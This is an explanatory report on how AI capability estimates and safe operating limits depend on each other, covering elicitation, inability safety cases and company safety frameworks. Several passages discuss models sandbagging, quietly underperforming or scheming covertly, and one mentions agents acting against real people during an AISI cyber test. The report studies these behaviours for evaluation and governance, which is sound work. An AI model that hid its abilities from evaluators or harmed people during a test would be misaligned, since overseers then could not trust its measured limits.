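# The circular dependence between capability estimates and safe operating limits

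## How capability estimates and operating limits depend on each other

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the governments that oversee them, decide what people may do with a model partly based on what it can do. A model that could help a novice break into a hospital's computers needs more protection than one that could not. Nobody can tell from a model's design whether it has such an ability, because developers train models on large amounts of data instead of programming each skill. Developers mostly find out which skills a model has by testing it after training.

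A *capability estimate* is a judgement, based on tests, of how well a model can do some kind of task. An *operating limit* is a restriction on how people may train, test, use or release the model. Estimates help determine limits, since a model that seems weak gets looser ones. Limits also affect estimates, because they determine which tests evaluators may run. An organisation can therefore base a limit on a poor estimate and so forbid the test that would have corrected the estimate.

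### Capability tests and elicitation

In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks and score the results. Some tests are lists of questions with known answers. In others the model works as an *agent*, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a command line. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has agents try to break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

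A simulated network stands in for the real networks an attacker might target. *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how evaluators usually base decisions on such stand-ins. They list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that resemble those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, the developer has to act, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk. If it can't, people tend to assume that the model lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state that assumption openly and defend it.

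A capability estimate depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance in a test. Evaluators can word the instructions more carefully. They can improve the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. They can allow more *inference compute*, the computing the model uses during a task, often counted in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks.

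*Safeguards* are measures that reduce harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or running *classifiers*, filters that detect and block such requests. They complicate capability estimates because evaluators cannot tell whether a model that refuses to hack is able to. Evaluators therefore often test with some safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy, or use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

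Evaluators call it *under-elicitation* when a model scores lower on a test than it could with better elicitation. The score alone doesn't show whether this has happened. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

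An agent that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, and no later test will overturn that finding. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is harder to interpret because the score is the same whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators did not elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when evaluators have elicited a model's best performance, so they conclude that tests of behaviour cannot supply an upper bound. Their example is an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error in software) in its first test and 71% after a different team gave it a new scaffold.

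The lower bound also has a weakness, because a success shows only that the model can do a proxy task. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from that set. Evaluators still have to judge how much danger the result implies, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

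More recent work supports the asymmetry. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It argues that tests of behaviour give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a model with an ability can behave exactly like a model without it. Evaluators call it *sandbagging* when a model performs below its ability on a test, whether by its own strategy or because someone trained it to.

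If skilled people spend months on elicitation and the model still fails, that is some evidence of inability, and better evidence than a failure after an afternoon's work. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in deployment. Much of the apparent contradiction with Barnett and Thiergart depends on what the bound has to cover. Redwood Research distinguishes between bounding what a human adversary could get out of the model by scaffolding or fine-tuning it and bounding what the model might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that did not appear in testing.

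The two sides are fairly close on human adversaries. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test could in principle show that a model adds nothing to the risk of misuse, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of it. Evaluators might be better if they have something attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the evaluations of 2024 came near the standard. For a model that causes harm on its own initiative, evaluators would have to get close to the most the model can do, not just outperform human attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that they have.

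### What an operating limit restricts

Limits can apply to a model's training, testing, internal use, and release. A limit on training might forbid another training run until the developer has better security against theft. A limit on testing might keep the model off the internet. A limit on internal use might forbid employees from letting the model change important software without review. Limits on release concern who gets access to the model and how. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but it cannot recall them afterward. Alternatively, it can keep the weights and offer access through an online interface that it can monitor and shut down.

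Company frameworks tie many such limits to a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. If a model is below the threshold, its developer can defend a loose limit by arguing that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. The asymmetry matters most for this kind of argument because its main support is tests that the model failed.

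A single operating limit can be loose about how a model is used and tight about how it is tested. For example, a developer may have modest *containment*, meaning the technical barriers and monitoring that keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. It may let employees use the model freely because the tests found nothing alarming, but forbid testers to connect a version without safeguards to the internet because the barriers are not good enough for that. The limit then restricts the evidence testers can gather about the model's capabilities.

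### The dependence in both directions

If the capability estimate is too low, the developer releases the model with loose limits, and many people start using it. They build scaffolds that the evaluators did not think of and spend more on computing than the evaluators could. Some of them find abilities that the tests missed. If the developer has published the weights by then, it cannot withdraw the model by tightening the limits.

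The operating limit also affects the capability estimate, though this gets less attention. Strong tests need access that a cautious limit withholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that evaluators may have to fine-tune a model, or let it interact repeatedly with the real world, and that both are harder to allow securely than a standard set of written questions. The caution is justified because a test can itself cause harm, even to organisations that had no part in training, testing or hosting the model (Lu, *Safe AI Evaluation*, 2026). Unexpected abilities can emerge during a test, and the evaluators may have deliberately switched off the safeguards that would otherwise contain them. For tests of this kind, the Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions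 and rehearse emergency shutdowns.

AISI has faced both pressures. It used to give agents open internet access in its cyber ranges, with the developers' classifiers off, to measure their maximum capability. After some agents acted against real people during a test in July 2026, AISI announced in its *Incident Report* (2026) that staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, which produced no new evidence about any model during the pause. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its testing only around the start of October.

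Restricting tests tends to lower capability estimates. An agent with internet access can download the tools it needs, as a human attacker would. Without access, its score may drop even though the model is just as dangerous in an attacker's hands. Evaluators who are not candid about what they could not try will report the low score without the wide uncertainty that should accompany it.

### A formal statement and a worked example

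A little notation makes the circle exact. Let L be an operating limit, and let e(L) be the strongest elicitation that L permits. A test with elicitation e produces a score, m(e). A rule, f, turns scores into limits. An organisation that starts with limit L tests as hard as L allows, obtains the score m(e(L)), and applies the rule, which returns the limit f(m(e(L))). The limit is *self-consistent* if the organisation ends up where it began:

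L = f(m(e(L)))

Mathematicians call such an L a fixed point. Nothing in the equation guarantees that there is only one.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model on 100 hacking tasks. The company requires basic containment for all work with the model if it solves fewer than 60, and strong containment, which costs far more, if it solves 60 or more. Basic containment allows only offline tests. Offline, the model solves 31 tasks with a plain scaffold and 46 with a better one, which is the most anyone can get it to solve without a connection. Strong containment would make it safe enough to test the model with internet access, and it would then solve 63.

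| Limit in force (L) | Strongest test permitted, e(L) | Tasks solved, m(e(L)) | Limit the rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic containment | Better scaffold, offline | 46 | Basic containment |
| Strong containment | Better scaffold, with internet access | 63 | Strong containment |

Each limit is consistent with the score measured under it. An auditor who visits the company under basic containment finds everything in order. After a score of 31, the evaluators improved the scaffold and tested as hard as the limit allows, and the score is still 14 tasks short of the threshold. Had the company begun with strong containment, the same auditor would have found a score of 63 and an expensive limit that the score fully justifies. The model and the rule are the same in both cases, which differ only in the containment the company started with.

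Suppose a second model matches the first on every offline test but solves only 52 tasks with internet access. Strong containment is not self-consistent for this model, because the company would rightly return to basic containment after seeing the score of 52. Under basic containment, the company cannot tell the two models apart, however often it repeats the offline tests, because they differ only on a test that the limit forbids. Self-consistency therefore means only that the permitted evidence does not contradict the limit. The limit can still be unsafe, because a thief who steals the first model will connect it to the internet, where it can solve 63 tasks.

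The company might keep a *safety margin* between the measured score and the threshold. The jump from 31 to 46 is a hint that elicitation matters for this model. But a margin of 10 tasks would trigger strong containment only at 50, above the model's score of 46. A margin of 15 would trigger it at 45, so the model would be strongly contained. The right margin depends on the 17 tasks that internet access adds, which an offline test does not measure.

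Keeping good records solves a related problem but not this one. Suppose a company bans internet tests when the model scores 60 or more and lifts the ban when it scores lower. The model scores 46 with the ban and 63 without it, so no limit is self-consistent, and a company that looked only at the latest score would alternate forever. It could stop by using the highest score on record. The company with basic containment cannot do this because nobody there has ever seen the 63.

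To measure the gap between a model's offline and online capabilities before outsiders do, someone has to permit a test that is not required at the model's existing scores. The company could pay for strong containment even though its own rule still requires only basic containment, or it could give the model to an outside evaluator that already has the stronger facilities. If it can do neither, it might estimate the gap from earlier models that it tested both offline and online, though the new model may gain more from a connection than they did.

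## Stating the limit and the estimate it rests on

The company in the worked example could write its limit in one line: employees may use the model under basic containment, because it is below the cyber threshold. Nobody could tell from that line that the evidence is a score of 46 on an offline test. A fuller version might read:

> Until 1 March, employees may use version 4 of the model for software work under basic containment. We think the model could not help a criminal with ordinary technical training to break into a hospital's network. We would take a score of 60 on our 100 hacking tasks as a sign that it could. Version 4 solved 46, working offline with almost no refusals and the best scaffold we could build in six weeks. We have not tested it with internet access, which anyone who stole it would have. This permission ends early if we train the model further, give it new tools, or learn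 that someone has got a higher score from it.

The paragraph specifies the harm (a break-in at a hospital), the actor (a criminal with ordinary training), a threshold, a test, the elicitation behind the score, the conditions of use and an expiry date. A reader can dispute any of these. A police officer might object that the gangs who attack hospitals have far more than ordinary training. A security engineer would notice that the permission makes sense only if nobody can steal the weights, so the company is relying on its containment as well as on the model's weakness. The one-line version makes the same assumptions without stating them, so a reader can't dispute them.

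The parts depend on one another. The actor determines how much elicitation is enough, since the evaluators have to get at least as much capability out of the model as that actor could. The conditions of use determine which actors matter. The estimate needs an expiry date even if the model doesn't change, because people outside the company keep building better scaffolds.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

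*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to argue to defend a limit like this one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Theirs is an inability argument, which has to show that the model couldn't do the harm even with no safeguards in place. A developer could argue instead that the safeguards would stop the model, or that the model could do the harm but reliably won't. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and because developers in 2024 largely relied on it, sometimes without stating it.

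The notation has three elements: claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Most arguments work by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can. Both need a *side-claim*, an assumption that justifies the step, such as that the split left nothing out. A *defeater* is a reason the evidence might not support the claim.

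The top claim in the cyber case is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't quantify the risk, because they think nobody can yet evaluate such a figure reliably and that giving one would suggest more rigour than the tests can deliver. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the model's benefits. In a real case, the developer would specify the deployment, because they would have to look further ahead when publishing the weights than when offering the model as an online service.

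The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones. Testers can't write tasks for an attack nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, will revise the case if something new turns up, and can respond effectively. So even an argument from inability relies partly on what the developer does after release.

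For conventional attacks, the developer lists *risk models*, each made up of an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model does not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". It needs to examine only the easiest risk models, since an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious concern in harder ones. This is one of the shakier steps because it assumes that AI models acquire skills in roughly the order that people do. An AI model might fail a beginner's task because it handles some tool clumsily, yet still spot a flaw in source code that an expert would miss.

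The next step is to substitute proxy tasks, which are capture-the-flag exercises where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Experts, or trials with people of known skill, should confirm that these tasks are good proxies. Evaluators can run the model alone, run it with a person supervising, or measure how much it helps people who attempt the tasks. The lowest-level claim is concrete enough to check, for instance that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

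Under-elicitation threatens the step from "it failed these tasks" to "it is bad at finding vulnerabilities", which depends on the side-claim that the tasks and the test conditions both represent the real world. A reviewer can challenge the part about conditions in several ways. Perhaps the model refused some tasks and the evaluators counted the refusals as failures. Perhaps an attacker could build a much better scaffold, as the second team did for GPT-4 Turbo, or pay for more tokens per task. The people in a trial of the model's help may have had too little practice with it. The model may have been sandbagging. A developer needs different evidence to answer each objection, and a general assurance that its evaluators followed best practice does not fully answer any of them.

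Goemans and colleagues want developers to write defeaters into the case, because an open defeater shows how the case could fail and where the developer needs another protection. In the example limit, the missing internet test is an open defeater. The company can't answer it with the tests it permits, but it can make the weights harder to steal.

### What reviewers found missing from a published case

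In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, so its tests differ from those in a cyber case, but the argument has much the same form. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developers oversee it. The company then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

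In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months with little input from Google DeepMind. They praise the argument as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a model, and commend the company for releasing the tests. Most of the gaps they found are in the parts that state the limit and when it applies.

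The reviewers could not tell which decision the case supported, or whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They did not know whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", but Google DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The users could be one research group or all of Google's about 185,000 employees, who are responsible for products such as Android, Chrome and Gmail.

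The case also lacked a justified period of validity. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem because situational awareness and some of the skills needed for stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. They recommend stating in a case which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Barrett and colleagues also objected to the substance. Google DeepMind argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers reply that accidents have done great damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the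 trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it supports their argument less than they suggest. The CrowdStrike loss is well above it, and one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. It might not refute a narrower claim, that anyone who *repeatedly* sabotages a company needs to be stealthy.

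### The elicitation that frameworks demand

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's most detailed elicitation requirements are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force until February 2026. To keep a model under the lighter of its safety standards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" ways of enhancing it. "Widely accessible" covered techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. Because attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, evaluators had to test versions of the model without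 safety training. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. If a model did badly, they had to check that the cause was a lack of ability and not a fault in the test.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes similar demands and ties them more directly to the adversary. Evaluators try to approximate everything that the adversary in a given threat model could extract, using the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, evaluators should also consider fine-tuning the model, because an adversary could. OpenAI still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model can sandbag,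 the company proposes either finding elicitation that overcomes the problem or replacing the measured score with a conservative upper bound.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, as published in July 2025, signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both what the relevant misusers could manage and the tools and scaffolds of the model's expected use. They must add a safety margin for under-elicitation and for gains after the assessment. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. A company's public documents may show little of how it does this. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a published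 summary of the fuller document that the Code requires.

A written requirement to test carefully does not guarantee that evaluators will do so. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes includes a 2024 review of its own compliance, which found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation. The evaluators had not always let the model reason step by step before answering, or taken the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk of serious under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps. An outsider could not have found the problem by reading the policy, so readers of a limit need to know what the evaluators did, not just which framework they worked under.

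### When an estimate expires

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to carry out a new full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. It defined this as a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in a model as if it had all come from training with more computing. Suppose that a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times its training compute. Effective compute has then risen by a factor of K. More computing and better algorithms both contribute, and the factors multiply:

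K = (growth in training compute) × (growth in algorithmic efficiency)

A developer that doubles both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms reaches K = 4 and must carry out a new assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold rise in total. At that pace, effective compute quadruples in log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would take effect first. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and quadruple in under four months, so the compute trigger would take effect first. Unlike a fixed schedule, this trigger requires more frequent tests as progress speeds up.

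Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, but this misses later gains. A new scaffold, for example, can make a finished model far more capable without any further pretraining. The company used calendar time to account for such gains because it had no metric for them. It also called measuring effective compute an open research question.

A very short expiry date can also make the estimate worse by requiring frequent retesting. Until October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment every three months. It lengthened the interval to six months because, by its account, the shorter one forced teams to keep running evaluations when they could have been improving them. Anthropic reported that one team finished three days late and achieved better elicitation because of the extra time.

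Google DeepMind relies on *alert thresholds*, which should warn its evaluators before a model reaches a critical capability level. The company's Frontier Safety Framework lists these critical levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. According to Barrett and colleagues' description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The estimate then covers models that nobody has tested, which is reasonable only if the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level exceeds the progress the company can make between rounds.

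| Framework | When a new assessment is due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation gains |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months for its models together; sooner for a public release significantly more capable than anything it has analysed publicly, or for an internal model with significantly greater risks |
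| OpenAI, version 2 | For each frontier model it plans to release, for a substantially stronger agent even if only staff will use it, and after a significant change in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, as Barrett and colleagues describe it | At regular intervals, with alert thresholds to cover models developed in between |

OpenAI's triggers for reassessment are all events, so the capability estimate for an unchanged model in an unchanged deployment has no expiry date. OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations as needed, but this depends on someone noticing the need.

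### Anthropic's rewrite and its critics

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had updated it to version 3.4 by July. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which discuss the threats it considers, the evidence about its models' abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains. The old policy matched thresholds to standards with defined safeguards, while the thresholds in the new one mainly call for "a strong argument". For help with known chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should argue strongly that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation, which is addressed to the whole industry, but does not guarantee that it will.

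Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its other reason is that it can't say in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, it also reported that ruling out that a model had passed one of its AI research thresholds was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

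The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author writes that people had come to see the old policy as a binding promise to pause alone under some conditions, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had said it might. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. GovAI thinks that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the changes and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

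For someone writing a limit, the dispute about promises matters less than the change in testing duties. Version 3.4 has no counterpart to the old list of elicitation requirements. The collective action problem doesn't explain this, because a company that tests a model without its safety training loses little ground to a rival that skips the test. The complaint about rigidity is more relevant, since elicitation methods do go out of date, but the old requirement to match what a realistic attacker could do was already fairly general. A company could drop the promise to pause and still keep that requirement.

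Risk Reports can still make an estimate visible. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists numbered claims, beginning with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its list of limitations begins with a defeater for that claim, the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The policy obliges Anthropic to report its evidence but leaves the amount of detail about elicitation largely to the company.

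The same report led to a disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe *or expect* a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly accounting for much of it. METR, an independent evaluator, saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

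Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that two Anthropic documents seem to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. If a limit refers only to "the threshold", readers can't tell which of these estimates it uses.

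### OpenAI's cyber thresholds and Astra

Anthropic's policy offers little to copy for a limit on hacking ability. Version 2.2 promised continuing assessment but had no formal cyber threshold, and the four thresholds in version 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI needs strong safeguards before it releases a model at either threshold, and at Critical it also needs them during development. The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development at Critical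 until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that it was. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical.

OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument for cyber with such a model. When it published the framework in April 2025, it could still write that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. For Astra, it had to argue that its safeguards would hold. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during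 internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Capability tests still matter because the company has to know what the model can do to judge whether a sandbox or a monitor can cope with it, and an underestimate would now lead to safeguards that are too weak.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Three months before that report, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. A limit that cites "the Preparedness Framework" should therefore give the version, because the threshold it refers to may change.

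### A checklist for a written limit

A reviewer can ask these questions about any written limit. If the document doesn't answer one of them, the reviewer doesn't yet know what assumptions the limit rests on.

- **Decision and system.** What does the limit permit, and for which version of the model? Does "the model" include its scaffold, tools, memory and safeguards?
- **Harm and actor.** How large a harm do the authors have in mind, and who would cause it? If the actor is the model itself, do they say so?
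- **Threshold.** What result would have led to a tighter limit, and did the authors choose it before they saw the score? Which version of which framework does it come from?
- **Link to the real world.** Why should failure on these tasks mean failure at the harm? Who checked that, and how?
- **Elicitation.** How often did the model refuse? Did the evaluators have at least the scaffolds, fine-tuning and computing that the named actor could get? What did they want to try but couldn't, and who or what prevented them?
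- **Kind of estimate.** Does the limit depend on tests of this model, on tests of an earlier one, or on a forecast?
- **Conditions.** Would the estimate still hold if somebody stole the weights, connected the model to the internet or opened it to the public?
- **Margin.** How far is the score from the threshold, and which errors and later gains is that distance supposed to cover?
- **Expiry.** On what date does the limit lapse, which events would end it sooner, and whose job is it to notice them?
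- **Open defeaters.** Which objections could the authors not answer, and what protects people if one of them turns out to be right?
- **Outside review.** Has anyone independent read the full version, and were they free to publish their disagreements?

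## Eliciting a model's abilities and checking that it worked

The company in the worked example raised its model's score from 31 tasks to 46 by improving the scaffold. Its evaluators also made other choices, deliberately or not: which version of the model to run, how to word the tasks, which tools to supply, how many tokens and attempts to allow, and whether to train the model on similar tasks first. Any of these can lower the score, and extra effort on one often can't make up for neglecting another. For example, a model that refuses to hack will probably still refuse if it is given ten times as many tokens.

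### Refusals and wording

Evaluators can deal with most refusals by using a helpful-only model, and the same model serves for many different tests. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training is likely to remove a bad habit if the model also shows it during that training. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up, as long as the developer includes some dangerous tasks. But a model that holds back only on a few especially important tests might never hold back in training, and would then keep the habit. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that if the training corrects only open refusals, the model may learn to underperform quietly.

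The wording of a task is even easier to change. In one group of tasks in Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, the model has to exploit a buffer overflow to make a program print a score that normal use can't produce. The instructions never mention a flaw. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, added one sentence mentioning it. With 20 attempts, the score of a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 out of 1. But evaluators can't try every wording, so they never know whether a better one exists.

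### Scaffolds and tools

Glazunov and Brand made that change while testing Naptime, a scaffold they built to find security flaws. In Meta's original test, the model saw a program's source code and had to reply with a single string that would crash or trick the program. It could not reason before answering or test the string. With Naptime, the model could browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The software then automatically checked whether the attempt had worked.

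| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Barnett and Thiergart use the jump on buffer overflows as their example, though they start from Meta's own figure of 0.05, while Project Zero's rerun gave 0.02. The gains on memory corruption were smaller. Naptime barely beat Meta's prompt with a single attempt and pulled ahead only over repeated attempts. Changing the test itself raised the one-attempt score more than Naptime did. Glazunov and Brand compiled the programs with a tool that detects memory errors more consistently, which doubled the one-attempt score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32.

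The last column instead corrects an overestimate. Some programs crashed whenever they read an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Evaluators who try hard to raise a score therefore have to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

Meta's researchers had concluded from the low scores they measured that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand, who measured much higher scores, still thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work. So Meta's conclusion may well have been right, but a score of 0.05 was poor evidence for it.

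A scaffold also has to suit the model. Across 20 attempts at the buffer overflows, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain the many tool calls that Naptime requires.

Newer models differ in this way too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on tasks involving web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a loop. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it starts.

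On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault on the provider's side, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The scaffold may not account for the whole gap, because ReAct also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold made a difference of only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

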